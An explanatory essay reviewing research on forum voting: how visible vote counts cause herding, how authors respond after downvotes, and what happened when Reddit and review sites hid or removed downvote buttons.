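Visible counts made success more unequal. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. In both experiments, all eight worlds had a higher coefficient than the independent group. Success was also less predictable. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, where popular songs also had the best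 positions.

The independent group's downloads measured quality, meaning how much people liked a song when they could not see what others had chosen. By this measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Someone who saw only one world could not have told how much of a hit's success was luck.

In a later study, Salganik and Watts showed participants false counts that inverted the songs' true popularity. According to Glenski and Weninger's summary, the false popularity became real over time. This study was closer to planting votes than the original experiment, though the manipulation was much larger than a single upvote.

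Unlike forum voters, Music Lab participants downloaded songs for themselves and had no equivalent of a downvote, so they could not correct an inflated count except by ignoring it. They also had little at stake, since the median participant listened to one song and downloaded none. Comparisons between the two experiments are weaker than comparisons within each, because the participants came from different parts of the recruiting site. In the first experiment 36% were female, against 74% in the second. Salganik and colleagues still suspected that they had underestimated the influence of other people's choices, because real markets also have advertising, critics and media attention.

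### Position and the visible number

An early upvote can attract later ones by raising the number readers see and, when items are sorted by votes, by putting the item in front of more readers. The Reddit experiments and the second Music Lab experiment can't separate these two effects.

Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, designed an experiment that could. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a list of 100 science stories and asked them to recommend some. One group saw the stories in a random order without vote counts. Hogg and Lerman used this group to estimate how appealing each story was and how much attention each position received, on the assumption that the two simply multiply:

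$$
P(\text{vote for story } s \text{ at position } p) = r_s \, v_p
$$

Here *r<sub>s</sub>* is the story's appeal, the chance that someone who looks at its title and summary votes for it, and *v<sub>p</sub>* is the chance that someone looks at position *p*. The researchers set *v<sub>p</sub>* to 1 for the top of the list and estimated that a story there got about five times as much attention as one in the middle. A story with an appeal of 0.2 would therefore get a vote from 20% of people if it was at the top and from about 4% if it was in the middle.

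Other groups saw the number of earlier votes beside each story. Hogg and Lerman found that, after allowing for appeal and position, stories with displayed counts in the top quarter of the range got about twice as many votes as those in the bottom quarter. The ratio was about three for appeal and four for position, so the visible number mattered roughly half as much as either. This is only a rough estimate, because the top quarter of the range contained 165 of about 81,000 observations.

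It is less clear whether visible counts change what people think of an item or only which items they look at. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues reanalysed the Music Lab data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012) and found that the counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Hogg and Lerman found an effect at both stages. People who opened a story voted for it 50% of the time without visible counts and 66% of the time with them. The increase also appeared when the researchers compared the same story with and without visible counts, so it was not just because people had opened better stories.

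The experiments may disagree because their tasks differed. Someone downloading a song is deciding whether to hear it again, and other people's choices help little once they have listened to it, whereas someone recommending a story is guessing what others will find worthwhile, and the vote count is evidence about that. An upvote on a forum is usually more like a recommendation, so forum votes are probably open to both kinds of influence.

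### Does herding make the ranking worse?

The jury theorem and the Wilson lower bound both require votes to be independent, and these experiments show that they are not. The experiments also show that the effects of early luck can persist. It doesn't follow that readers would be better off without votes.

Muchnik and colleagues compared comments that had a fake vote with comments that did not, but both kinds went on to receive ordinary votes from the same users. The experiment had no version of the site without voting, so it could not measure how voting as a whole affected readers. A 25% boost may also have little effect on a ranking. It would lift a comment from 20 points to 25, above a rival with 22 but still far below one with 100. The boost would distort the ranking more if a few comments got most of the benefit, as happened with Reddit posts.

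Hogg and Lerman came closer to testing the ranking itself, because they had estimated each story's appeal from people who saw no votes. They then checked how well the final vote totals matched appeal, with and without visible counts. In one arrangement, every new vote moved a story to the top of the list. The correlation between votes and appeal was 0.77 without visible counts and 0.79 with them. In another, the order never changed, and the correlation was 0.45 without counts and 0.34 with them. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with only two runs of each arrangement the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. The order of the list affected the correlation much more than the counts did.

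Visible counts made the vote totals more unequal, so herding widened the winners' lead but did not clearly change which stories won. Seeing the counts also saved participants effort, cutting their time on the task by about 20%. Among participants who opened any stories, those who could see the counts opened 2.5 on average, compared with 4.3 for those who could not.

That result is fairly reassuring, but it concerns only appeal, meaning whether other workers liked the look of a story. Only about a quarter of participants opened even one story. A high correlation between votes and appeal would count as a success even if the attractive headlines led to stories that were wrong. A better test for a forum would randomly show some readers a page sorted by votes and others a page in random order, then ask outside judges to assess what each group had read. The vote-planting experiments leave open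 what such a test would find. Aral told MIT News that the team was not arguing for an end to crowd ratings. He wanted sites to design them with herding and manipulation in mind.

### Hiding scores for a while

One such design would hide a comment's score until it has collected some independent votes. Reddit has offered a version of this since 2013, letting moderators of subreddits, its topic-based communities, hide the scores of new comments for up to a day. But people can still sort comments by score during that time, so high-scoring comments keep the advantage of a high position, which was a stronger influence than the visible score in Hogg and Lerman's experiment.

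*How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) compared 34 programming and data science subreddits that hid scores with 34 similar ones that showed them. Where scores were hidden, posts were more likely to get a reply (80% against 71%), and replies with links, which the researchers counted as a sign of quality, were slightly more common. But posts with replies received fewer blocks of code where scores were hidden (an average of 0.14 per post, against 0.24) and more poor replies (0.16, against 0.10).

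Tausczik and Cupani argue that visible scores make it harder for a new comment to get attention, which discourages some people from contributing. But high scores also bring public recognition, which gives people a reason to make the effort of writing code. This is plausible, but moderators chose whether to hide scores, so the comparison was not an experiment. Before the researchers matched similar communities, the subreddits that hid scores had about twice as many moderators as those that didn't, and matching can only account for differences that someone has measured. The large effect on effort is also odd given how briefly scores were hidden. At least half of the subreddits that hid them did so for an hour or less, so authors there soon got public recognition anyway.

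The study counted a reply as poor if moderators had deleted it or if its score was zero or below. Hiding scores could raise that count even if the writing is no worse, because users who can't see that a reply has an unfairly low score may not upvote it to compensate. The study did not measure herding or accuracy, so it doesn't show whether hiding scores achieves its main purpose.

The same loss of corrections came up in a debate on LessWrong, a discussion forum where readers vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it. In *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, TurnTrout cited the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues and proposed hiding both scores for a comment's first hour. One commenter objected that they often countered unfair downvotes and could not do so without seeing the scores. Hiding scores might therefore prevent upward herding but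 also stop readers from correcting fake downvotes.

A more basic objection was that people need scores to decide what to read. One participant estimated that they read about 10% of what they scroll past, and said even the difference between 2 points and 35 affects whether they read a comment. Hogg and Lerman's finding that visible counts save effort supports this objection.

There is little evidence about herding on LessWrong. In *LW anchoring experiment*, the pseudonymous writer gwern randomly upvoted or downvoted articles by eight authors and left a short comment announcing each vote. A month later, the average scores of the two groups differed by about ten points, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The test also could not separate the effect of the vote from that of the comment, because the two always came together.

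Another suggestion in the LessWrong debate was to let readers choose between seeing scores and voting, or to give less weight to votes from people who had already seen the score. Busy readers could then still use scores to decide what to read, while others voted independently. It would be difficult to find enough people to read without the scores. One user who hid them soon lost the motivation to read anything on the site, and turned them back on after about a week.

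## How authors behave after a downvote

The experiments with planted votes tested how one early vote affected a post's later reception. To find out whether votes make people write better, researchers have to follow authors from one post to the next. Most of the studies that do this find that people who receive downvotes usually keep posting, often more than before, although the theory of operant conditioning predicts that they will write less of whatever earned the downvotes. Researchers disagree about whether downvoted authors' later posts are better or worse.

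### Matched pairs on four news sites

The main evidence that downvotes do harm comes from Cheng and colleagues' analysis of comments on CNN, Breitbart, IGN and Allkpop. Among comments with at least ten votes, they counted the quarter with the lowest upvote shares on each site as punished and the quarter with the highest as praised. On CNN, punished comments had at most 73% upvotes and praised comments had 100%. The upvote share of an author's later comments fell after a punished comment but stayed about the same after a praised one.

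The fall could mean that these authors had started writing worse comments, or that readers had turned against them and were downvoting comments they otherwise wouldn't have. Cheng and colleagues used their text-only model, which works from pairs of neighbouring words, to distinguish between these explanations.

They then looked for pairs of authors who had written equally good comments, according to the model, but received opposite verdicts. The two predictions had to agree to within 0.0001. The researchers also matched the authors on number of words, on how many comments they had posted before, and on how well readers had received those comments. On CNN this produced 35,640 pairs, with these averages:

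| CNN authors | Predicted upvote share of the comment | Length in words | Earlier comments by the author | Upvote share of earlier comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praised, before matching | 0.885 | 42.1 | 507 | 0.833 |
| Punished, before matching | 0.810 | 34.5 | 735 | 0.650 |
| Praised, after matching | 0.828 | 29.8 | 596 | 0.669 |
| Punished, after matching | 0.828 | 30.0 | 607 | 0.668 |

The outcome was the predicted upvote share of each author's next three comments. In 70 to 80% of cases, the vote on the original comment had almost reached its final value by the time the author posted again, so most authors could have known how it was received. The two authors in each pair had been writing equally well before the vote. Afterward, on all four sites, the downvoted authors' text got worse, while the upvoted authors' text showed no consistent change.

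Readers' votes fell much further than the quality of the text did. When a downvoted CNN commenter posted again in the same thread, the new comment's upvote share averaged 48 percentage points below the share expected from its text. A comment whose wording would normally get 80% upvotes might get 32%.

Punished authors also commented about 30% more often than before, while praised authors commented 20% more often and authors whose comments had drawn no votes commented 15% less often. Punished authors were more likely than praised ones to stay on the site, and in the following week they were more likely to downvote other people. Cheng and colleagues concluded that downvotes can spread bad behaviour through a community, and that ignoring a bad comment might work better than punishing it.

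### Weak points in the comparison

Writing quality declined only slightly. Cheng and colleagues report an average effect size of about 0.19. This means that text written after negative feedback was worse than the text it was paired with roughly 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The lower limit they give for the four sites, 0.06, corresponds to about 53%. With tens of thousands of pairs, even a difference that small is statistically significant.

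The result also depends on a weak text model. The model uses word pairs, which can't reliably distinguish a sincere compliment from a sarcastic one. The correlation between its predictions and actual upvote shares was only 0.22, so it explained about 5% of the variation in votes. It explained 25% of the variation in the outside readers' good-or-bad labels, compared with 12% for the actual upvote share. The model therefore predicts what outsiders think of a comment better than the votes do, but it still leaves most of the variation in those opinions unexplained.

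If the model fails to capture something that voters notice, the two comments in a pair may not have been equally good. Suppose an author's comments have a predicted upvote share of 0.85 on calm days and 0.79 on angry ones. On an angry day, the author writes a sneering comment in ordinary words, and the model predicts a share of 0.83. Readers notice the sneer and vote it down. The author is still angry when writing the next three comments, which average 0.79. The data would show a drop of 0.04 after the punishment, even though the punishment changed nothing. Anything that makes bad comments come in bursts could produce the same pattern, and would also explain why punished authors post more often. Researchers could test this directly by asking outside readers to label the paired comments and checking whether they found the punished ones worse.

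Cheng and colleagues considered one version of this problem, the flame war, in which two people trade insults under the same article. Flame wars usually stay in one thread, but they found that the decline was about as large when the author's later comments were in other threads. The voters also changed greatly from one comment to the next, so hostile voters did not seem to be following authors around. This is good evidence against the flame-war explanation but weaker evidence against the bad-mood one, because someone who is angry about an election can be angry under several different articles.

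The CNN averages raise another doubt. The matched punished authors had an average upvote share of 0.668 on their earlier comments, below the 0.73 cut-off for punishment, so many of them had received roughly their usual reception. It is not obvious why one more poor reception should make someone write worse, and a passing bad spell seems at least as likely to explain the decline. The praised authors in the pairs were unusual because they had an equally poor record but had just written something that every voter liked. Their failure to improve may not be good evidence about authors who are popular all the time.

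The posting figures may have a simpler explanation. A comment can collect ten votes only if people read it, and a thread with many readers also offers more to reply to. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), a study of gun discussions on Reddit, cites earlier research in which downvoted content attracted more engagement and more negative responses than upvoted content. An author who returns to answer hostile replies will post more often, and the replies would be as much a cause as the votes.

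### Karma losses on Reddit

Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram tried to account for the fact that people who attract downvotes differ from people who don't. They followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days and collected nearly two million comments from more than 32,000 subreddits, according to *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026). They recorded how each comment's score changed over the next two weeks.

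The method relies on left-digit bias, the tendency to pay most attention to the first digit of a number. A drop in karma from 101 to 99 is the same size as a drop from 102 to 100, but it is easier to notice because the leading digit changes. Whether a user started at 101 or 102 is nearly random, and should have little to do with temper or writing ability. If the two groups then behave differently, it is probably because more of the first group noticed the loss.

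Users with the more noticeable loss were more likely to post again. The researchers think these users were trying to repair their reputations, because they posted more until their karma returned to its earlier level. They kept commenting in the communities that had downvoted them and also started commenting in new ones. In the paper's abstract, which Lewis (2026) reprints in *Selling Advice*, the increase in posting is relative to no feedback.

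This comparison is cleverer than matching on a weak text model, but it measures something narrower. Both groups had lost the same amount of karma, so it isolates the effect of the loss being more conspicuous. It also depends on users near a round number. Someone at 99 has an obvious target one point away, unlike someone at 100, so some of the extra posting may come from wanting to get back to three digits.

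Authors can also easily regain karma by posting more, without writing any better. If their comments average two points each, ten more will make up for a loss of twenty.

To measure the effect on wording, the researchers used Google's language software to identify the topics in each comment and rate how intense the wording about them was. According to the University of Michigan, they compared comments whose vote scores fell from positive to negative with the same user's other comments whose scores fell without changing sign. When an intense comment's score fell below zero, its author tended to use milder language the next time they mentioned that topic. The team found no equivalent effect from positive feedback.

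Authors tend to follow an unusually heated comment with a calmer one anyway, so this comparison works only if the comments that stayed above zero were equally heated at the start. It also leaves out people who never mentioned the topic again. Milder comments are also not necessarily better. "The vaccine may have some worrying side effects" is milder than "the vaccine is poison", but neither wording shows whether the author has checked the evidence. The researchers asked whether a site where everyone drifts towards moderate opinions might itself be an echo chamber, and they left open whether the result would hold for more emotionally charged topics such as politics and religion.

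### Who stays and who never posts

A study of people who use r/changemyview, a subreddit where users state an opinion and invite others to argue against it, gives some support to the finding that users don't leave after downvotes. In *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards*, Efstratiou (2024) traced 10.1 million comments by 76,800 people who used the subreddit in 2018, noting where each person commented next and how readers had scored their previous few comments. After three comments in one kind of community, people made their next comment in the same kind of community 91% to 98% of the time, whatever the scores. They were very slightly more likely to stay after three downvoted comments in a row than after three upvoted ones.

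Much of this persistence may just be people finishing a conversation. Efstratiou also notes that downvotes may matter more over a longer period, and that r/changemyview users expect disagreement.

Efstratiou's other results suggest that downvotes may not always moderate opinion. In four partisan subreddits, such as r/The_Donald and r/SandersForPresident, members who also took part in r/changemyview generally used less hostile language than similar members who didn't, but their comments scored between 2.5% and 19% lower on average. The differences between typical users were small, and the r/Conservative gap may have been due to chance. Still, where votes favour the more partisan members, an author who wants to recover lost karma has a reason to become less moderate.

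All these studies follow people who have already posted, but the fear of downvotes may affect people before they post. Someone who reads a hostile thread and decides to say nothing leaves no comment for researchers to match. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* argues that downvotes strongly affect whether people join discussions about guns with the other side, and that hiding or removing downvotes could reduce the fear of a backlash. Chen and Han studied this earlier stage in a survey experiment, described by The Society Pages, in which participants imagined posting their views on COVID-19 social distancing anonymously in a public forum. The possibility of dislikes did not deter women from posting, though an imagined dislike probably bothers people less than a real one.

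### Reviewers

Reviews of products and restaurants have a clearer purpose than comments on the news. A shopper who votes a review unhelpful often means that it left out something they needed to know, and the reviewer can fix that.

Shen, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Penalty or Reward?*, modelled two decisions by Amazon reviewers: whether to write a review in a given period, and how much effort, adjusted for quality, to put into it. They assumed that both decisions depend on the reviewer's motivation, which cannot be observed directly. It carries over from one period to the next and changes as the reviewer receives votes or gains or loses reputation. Negative votes and losses of reputation both raised motivation.

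With the fitted model, the researchers could simulate an Amazon without these penalties:

| Simulated change | Chance of reviewing, short term | Chance of reviewing, long term | Effort, short term | Effort, long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negative feedback | −7.85% | −2.39% | −14.82% | −4.50% |
| No loss of reputation | −2.82% | −1.40% | −7.52% | −3.45% |

The short-term change in effort shrinks by more than two-thirds in the long term. These figures are predictions from a model, which assumes that reviewers on a site without negative votes would otherwise behave as they do now. Losing reputation affected anonymous and inexperienced reviewers more than others.

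A plausible reason for the increase is that a negative vote shows that somebody read the review. An earlier study of product reviewers, *Is Negative Feedback Better than No Feedback?* (Shen and Liu, 2018), suggested that negative votes act as a challenge and as a sign of attention. It also found that voters try to balance the votes already cast, much as users corrected unfair downvotes on the site that Muchnik and colleagues studied. A reviewer who gets a negative vote may therefore soon get a positive one.

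Restaurant reviewers responded similarly. *Negative Peer Feedback and User Content Generation* (Zhu, Khern-am-nuai and Yu, 2023) used detailed records of users' activity over time on a review platform. Compared with reviewers who got no feedback, those who got negative feedback were more likely to stay, and those who stayed wrote more often and wrote better reviews. An earlier version, *Any Feedback is Welcome* (Zhu, Khern-am-nuai and Yu, 2021), inferred that removing the downvote button was probably not the best solution, because getting no feedback is worse than getting negative feedback. This doesn't settle what happens when a whole platform removes the button. *Fewer Reviews but Better Content* (Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) studied a restaurant site that did so.

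### Programmers' questions and answers

Downvotes appear to drive some contributors away from Stack Overflow. Yang (2020), in *Effects of Peer Penalty on Online Community Participation*, used a rule change to study this effect. Users had lost a small amount of reputation for each downvote they cast, until the site removed this deduction for downvotes on questions. A mediocre question posted after the change was therefore more likely to be downvoted than an equally mediocre one posted before it, for a reason that did not depend on the asker.

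Downvotes on a question made its author less likely to ask or answer again. Those who returned wrote longer posts, which Yang takes as evidence that they were trying harder to avoid another downvote. Yang concludes that penalties improve the quality of contributions but reduce their quantity.

Length is at best a measure of effort, though, and the average can rise without anybody trying harder. Suppose that 50 people write 100-word questions and 50 write 200-word questions, for an average of 150 words. If downvotes drive away 30 of the first group and 10 of the second, the average rises to 167 words, although nobody has changed how they write. A site might be happy to lose mostly short questions, but the votes wouldn't have taught the remaining authors anything. The same caution applies to the restaurant study, because the researchers could measure the quality of later reviews only for people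 who wrote again.

Studies of people who answer questions are harder to reconcile, even when they come from the same researcher. Shankar (2015), in *Online Reputational Loss Aversion*, reported that Stack Overflow users posted more answers after an upvote and many more after a downvote. Shankar (2022) reported fewer answers after either kind of vote, with the larger drop after a downvote. The later analysis covered about 1.2 million data points and focused on regular contributors.

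Both versions conclude that people react more strongly to losing reputation than to gaining it, about twice as strongly in the later one. But the direction of the reaction changed between versions, and a site deciding whether to keep its downvote button needs to know that direction. The effect of votes on answering is hard to isolate because someone who writes twenty answers in a week will collect more votes of both kinds than someone who writes two, and the votes may arrive just as a burst of activity is ending. Small differences in how an analysis handles this can determine whether votes seem to encourage or discourage answers.

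### Upvotes given at random

Two experiments on authors avoided that difficulty by using random assignment. Both gave people extra upvotes, so they test only the reward half of the conditioning theory.

In *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, Jiang (2025) ran an experiment on Stack Overflow with 12,182 people, many of them new or not very active. Between August 2023 and January 2024, Jiang gave one anonymous upvote to a recent answer by each person in a randomly chosen group, then tracked everyone until July. The upvote, worth 10 points of reputation, raised the chance of answering again by about 15%, which would take a 40% chance to 46%. The difference lasted at least four months.

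The quality and effort of later answers stayed about the same overall. People whose earlier answers had been poor may have improved, but Jiang describes the evidence for this as only suggestive.

People who received the upvote also voted more themselves. They were 7.3% more likely to cast an upvote and about 20% more likely to cast a downvote. The news commenters who downvoted others after being downvoted may have done so out of resentment, but on Stack Overflow people also cast more downvotes after receiving an upvote.

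On Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, upvotes seem to have improved the answers too. *When Recognition Outweighs Popularity* (White, 2025) describes an experiment in which Mengxia Zhang and colleagues randomly gave 1,696 users either extra upvotes or extra followers and tracked them for 303 days. Extra upvotes led users to write more answers, and longer and better ones, for over three months. Extra followers had no comparable benefit, and some users who were already popular or active contributed less. A language model graded the quality of nearly 13,000 answers. If it favored longer answers, some of the measured improvement in quality could reflect the increase in length.

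Observational evidence from a board game site is consistent with the Zhihu results. Paridar, Ameri and Honka (2023) found that likes and tips from other users led to more posts, which were also longer, politer and more informative, though less timely. Praise on the news sites increased posting without consistently changing the text, which is closer to the effect of Jiang's upvotes.

### Why the findings differ

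The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Setting | Vote | Design | Later quantity | Later quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | News comments | Down | Matched pairs, punished against praised | 30% more frequent | Worse, as predicted from the text |
| Deolankar and colleagues | Reddit comments | Down | Noticeable against less noticeable karma losses; for tone, scores that turned negative | More | Milder wording after intense comments |
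| Efstratiou | r/changemyview | Down | Sequences of comments | Users stayed | Not measured |
| Shen and colleagues | Amazon reviews | Down | Statistical model and simulation | More | More effort |
| Zhu and colleagues | Restaurant reviews | Down | Activity records, compared with no feedback | More | Better, among those who stayed |
| Yang | Stack Overflow questions | Down | Change in the cost of downvoting | Less | Longer posts |
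| Shankar, 2015 | Stack Overflow answers | Down | Statistical adjustment of activity records | More | Not reported |
| Shankar, 2022 | Stack Overflow answers | Down | Activity records of regular contributors | Less | Not reported |
| Jiang | Stack Overflow answers | Up | Random upvotes | 15% more likely to answer again | Stable |
| Zhang and colleagues | Zhihu answers | Up | Random upvotes | More | Better, as graded by a language model |
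| Paridar and colleagues | Board game site | Likes | Activity records | More | Longer, politer, more informative |

The studies disagree about quality partly because they measure it differently. After a downvote, the predicted upvote share, mildness and length of the same author's posts can move in different directions. Someone stung by a downvote might write a longer and more careful comment defending the same unpopular view, which would count as an improvement by the measure used for Stack Overflow and a decline by the one used for CNN. None of the downvote studies checked whether the later posts were more accurate, which is the measure closest to what a reader would want.

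The comparison group also matters. Cheng and colleagues compared the writing of punished authors with that of praised ones, while Zhu and colleagues compared negative feedback with none. Both findings could hold on the same site if authors write best after praise, worse after a downvote and worst when nobody responds. On both the news sites and the review sites, authors contributed least when nobody responded.

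The chance to win back karma probably explains part of the extra posting on Reddit, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the Amazon simulation, removing negative votes reduced effort about twice as much as removing losses of reputation. Downvoted askers left Stack Overflow despite its prominent reputation system. One difference is that a Reddit comment takes a minute to write and there is always another chance to earn karma, whereas a good programming question takes work and only arises when somebody is stuck. An asker who feels unwelcome can also look for help elsewhere.

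How authors react may also depend on whether a downvote hides their post. *Research about online communities with upvotes and downvotes*, a LessWrong discussion of the news-site study, points out that some sites leave downvoted comments as visible as upvoted ones. Someone who wants to annoy people loses nothing from a downvote on those sites, but loses their audience if the site hides the comment.

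The type of content also affects whether an author can learn from a downvote. A downvoted restaurant review may leave out prices, and a downvoted question may leave out the error message, so the author can guess what to add. A downvoted political comment may be rude, false or just unwelcome to the majority, and an author who believes the comment was right will probably blame the voters.

The designs differ most in how well they separate the effect of a vote from the effect of the post that earned it. In Jiang and Zhang's study, chance decided who got an upvote, so it is fairly safe to say that an upvote brings people back. No study in the table assigned downvotes at random. Muchnik and colleagues planted downvotes at random, but they measured what happened to the comments rather than what their writers did next. It would be a much stronger test of whether downvotes improve writing to follow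 those writers for a few months and have outside readers grade their next comments without knowing who had received the fake vote.

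## What happened where downvotes were removed or hidden

Studies that follow individual authors miss some effects of a downvote button. The button may deter people who never get a downvote, it lets readers object without writing a reply, and it changes which posts everyone sees. Comparing a whole community before and after the button is removed captures these effects together. The results differ between communities, partly because some hid the button without disabling it.

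### Why communities turned downvotes off, and sometimes back on

Reddit moderators could hide the downvote button by editing their subreddit's style sheet, the file that controls how its pages look. Users could still downvote by using a phone app or a keyboard shortcut, or by switching off the custom style.

Moderators and members gave several reasons for removing or hiding downvotes. Some small communities thought they could keep order without them. Communities for creative work, such as one for writers of young adult fiction, worried that negativity would discourage people who were still learning. Others complained that members downvoted whatever they disagreed with, or that a few users downvoted every new post, so posts disappeared before anyone saw them. *Upvotes?* (Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff, 2023) found that r/exmuslim had turned downvotes off because people were abusing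 the button, while other subreddits wanted to give members a "safe space".

Some members objected that they used downvotes to shape their subreddit, and that without them they would have no quick way to mark spam and false or irrelevant posts. Several subreddits brought the button back, one after only ten hours. Some had hidden it only as a trial or to get through a rush of new members. Others decided that hiding it was unfair because only some readers could still downvote, or preferred to keep it and display clear rules for its use.

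These reasons make the results harder to study. If moderators hide downvotes during an unusually bad month, the next month will probably be better whatever they do.

### Fewer restaurant reviews, but better ones

A platform that disables downvotes for everybody avoids the problem of readers who can still use them. Yu and colleagues studied a restaurant review site that did this, using a method called regression discontinuity in time. The researcher fits one trend to the period before the change and another to the period after it, and measures the gap between them on the day of the change. A simple version is

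$$
Y_t = a + b\,t + \tau A_t + c\,t A_t + e_t
$$

Here *Y<sub>t</sub>* is the outcome on day *t*, such as the number of reviews, and the change happens at *t* = 0. *A<sub>t</sub>* is 0 before the change and 1 after it, *b* is the trend before the change, *c* is any difference in the trend afterward, and *e<sub>t</sub>* is day-to-day noise. The estimated effect is *τ*, the jump in the outcome at *t* = 0.

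Suppose the earlier trend predicts 1,000 reviews on the day of the change, and the later trend starts at 900. The estimated effect is −100 reviews. This is more convincing than comparing one year's average with the next, because a gradual trend can't produce a sudden drop. But the whole site changed on the same day, so the method can't separate the effect of removing the button from the effect of anything else that happened then. If a rival site opened that day and took 60 of the reviews, the estimate would still be −100. The method also works best for measuring the immediate response, which may differ from how people behave once they are used to the new design.

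Yu and colleagues found that people wrote fewer but better reviews after the site removed downvotes. The drop in number was larger among long-standing reviewers, and the researchers' tests suggest that a feeling of unfairness caused it. Perhaps experienced reviewers resented losing a way to object to careless reviews. Quality improved in several ways, mainly among reviewers with few followers. The researchers think those who kept writing wanted to stand out, which makes sense for people who don't yet have an audience.

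The average could also have risen because people who wrote poor reviews stopped. That is less likely to be the whole explanation, since the site mostly lost reviews from its veterans, who have had the most practice. It is still possible, though, because a reviewer can have a long history on a site and still have few followers.

The Amazon simulation predicted less effort without negative votes, which fits the fall in quantity but not the improvement in reviews. Reviews may have improved because the restaurant site's downvotes were a poor guide to quality. *Review Helpfulness Scores vs. Review Unhelpfulness Scores* (Yu, Gutt and Khern-am-nuai, 2024) found that "unhelpful" votes had little to do with most characteristics of the review, and more to do with whether the voters had received such votes themselves. In the contest models, authors try less hard when the votes that rank them are noisier.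 If downvotes were mostly retaliation, removing them would have made the remaining votes a better guide to quality, and careful writing more worthwhile.

### More posts on a discussion forum

Khern-am-nuai, Yoo and colleagues (2020), in *Haters Gonna Hate?*, found that both posts and replies increased significantly after an online discussion forum removed the downvote.

The average sentiment of replies did not change significantly, although people who can no longer downvote might be expected to write hostile replies instead. Replies also mentioned product attributes more often and covered a more even spread of topics, which the researchers took as signs that they contained more information. Those measures don't depend on votes, but they also don't show whether what a reply says about a product's battery life or screen size is correct.

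The two sites may differ because a forum reader can reply to a bad post. A diner who thinks a restaurant review is unfair has less reason to reply, and may feel that the site has stopped policing its reviews.

### Voting and political talk on Reddit

The largest study of the question compares subreddits where people could see both buttons, only the upvote button, or neither. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues collected 155 million comments from 55 political subreddits between 2010 and 2018. Nine of them changed which buttons were visible during that time.

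Two people labelled 4,500 comments for features such as structured arguments, emotional language and calls to action. The researchers trained a language model on these labels, used it to label the remaining comments, and combined the features into scores for three kinds of political talk. Deliberative talk gives reasons and evidence. Civic talk appeals to a shared identity and proposes specific action. Demagogic talk relies on emotion, unsupported claims and hostility towards another group. The civic score depended mostly on collective language such as "we" and "our", so a rise in it doesn't necessarily mean that people were proposing specific action.

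To estimate the effect of each change, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design. They matched every subreddit that changed its buttons with one that didn't, choosing matches whose scores had moved in a similar way beforehand. The basic calculation is

$$
\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})
$$

where *T* is the subreddit that changed and *C* is its match. Suppose unsupported claims fall from 11% to 9% of comments in a subreddit that hides downvotes, and from 10% to 9% in its match. The estimated effect is a fall of one percentage point, because the other point would probably have happened anyway. This removes the influence of anything that affects both subreddits equally, such as an election, which a simple before-and-after comparison can't do. It still assumes that the two would have continued to move in parallel if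 neither had changed.

The full model also adjusted for the year, for how deep in a thread each comment appeared, and for rules such as bans on trolling or hate speech. The results were as follows:

| Change in visible buttons | Subreddits that changed | Deliberative talk | Civic talk | Demagogic talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both votes to upvotes only | 7 | More | More | Less |
| Upvotes only to no votes | 6 | Less | Less | More |
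| Both votes to no votes | 2 | Less | Less | More |

Six of the seven subreddits in the first row later hid upvotes too, so they also appear in the second row. On these measures, political discussion was best with only upvotes and worst with no votes.

The scores have no natural units, so percentages from individual subreddits give a better idea of the size of the changes. On r/politics, unsupported arguments fell from 11% to 9% of comments after moderators hid downvotes, while fact-related and structured arguments rose from 47% to 49%. On r/Conservative, demagogic arguments rose from 13% to 16% when upvotes disappeared as well. These changes are modest and don't account for trends elsewhere. Deliberative talk was declining across all the subreddits, so even a small rise on r/politics went against the trend. But the paper also gives a second, much lower figure of 5.8% for unsupported arguments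 on r/politics when both buttons were visible, so the directions of the changes are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues call their findings mainly observational. They argue that moderators changed the buttons because of how people voted, or out of principle, not because of how people argued. This is doubtful, since a community whose members downvote every dissenter may well be arguing badly too. A surge of hostile newcomers could cause both problems, and comparison with a matched subreddit that had no such surge would not reveal this. The model for the first row used 48 million comments, but only seven communities made that change, so anything else happening in those seven could have influenced the result.

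Any real improvement would be in how people argued, not necessarily in how accurate they were. The researchers counted a comment as fact-related if it supported its claim with a link, a relevant personal experience or a common-sense reason. They didn't check whether the claims were true, so a comment linking to a false story could count.

### Hidden buttons that still worked

The subreddits with "no votes" still had some votes, because many people could vote without seeing the buttons. This would normally make the effect of removing votes look smaller, since part of the community carries on as before. These subreddits also can't show how people would behave if nobody could vote.

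The same problem affected a field experiment on r/politics. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues reported that the experiment drew in more people who had not previously commented on political subreddits. But participants in *A pilot study conducted on r/politics on Reddit*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, pointed out that the 55% of users on mobile could still downvote and that the experiment had too little data for firm conclusions.

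*Effects of Hiding Downvote Button on Commenting*, an unsigned draft paper, followed 21 subreddits before and after they hid the downvote button, covering 14,447 posts and 96,386 comments. It found that posts received about 24% fewer comments once the button was hidden, after allowing for the date and the number of subscribers. A separate comparison of 517 subreddits, 209 of which had hidden the button, found a difference of only 2%.

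The draft's hypothesis was that people would comment more, and more negatively, if they couldn't downvote. Instead, both negative and positive language became slightly weaker, and the overall balance did not change. One possible explanation in the draft is that a post without downvotes looks less controversial, and people like to join a controversy. Another is that people are more willing to write something after taking the small step of clicking the down arrow.

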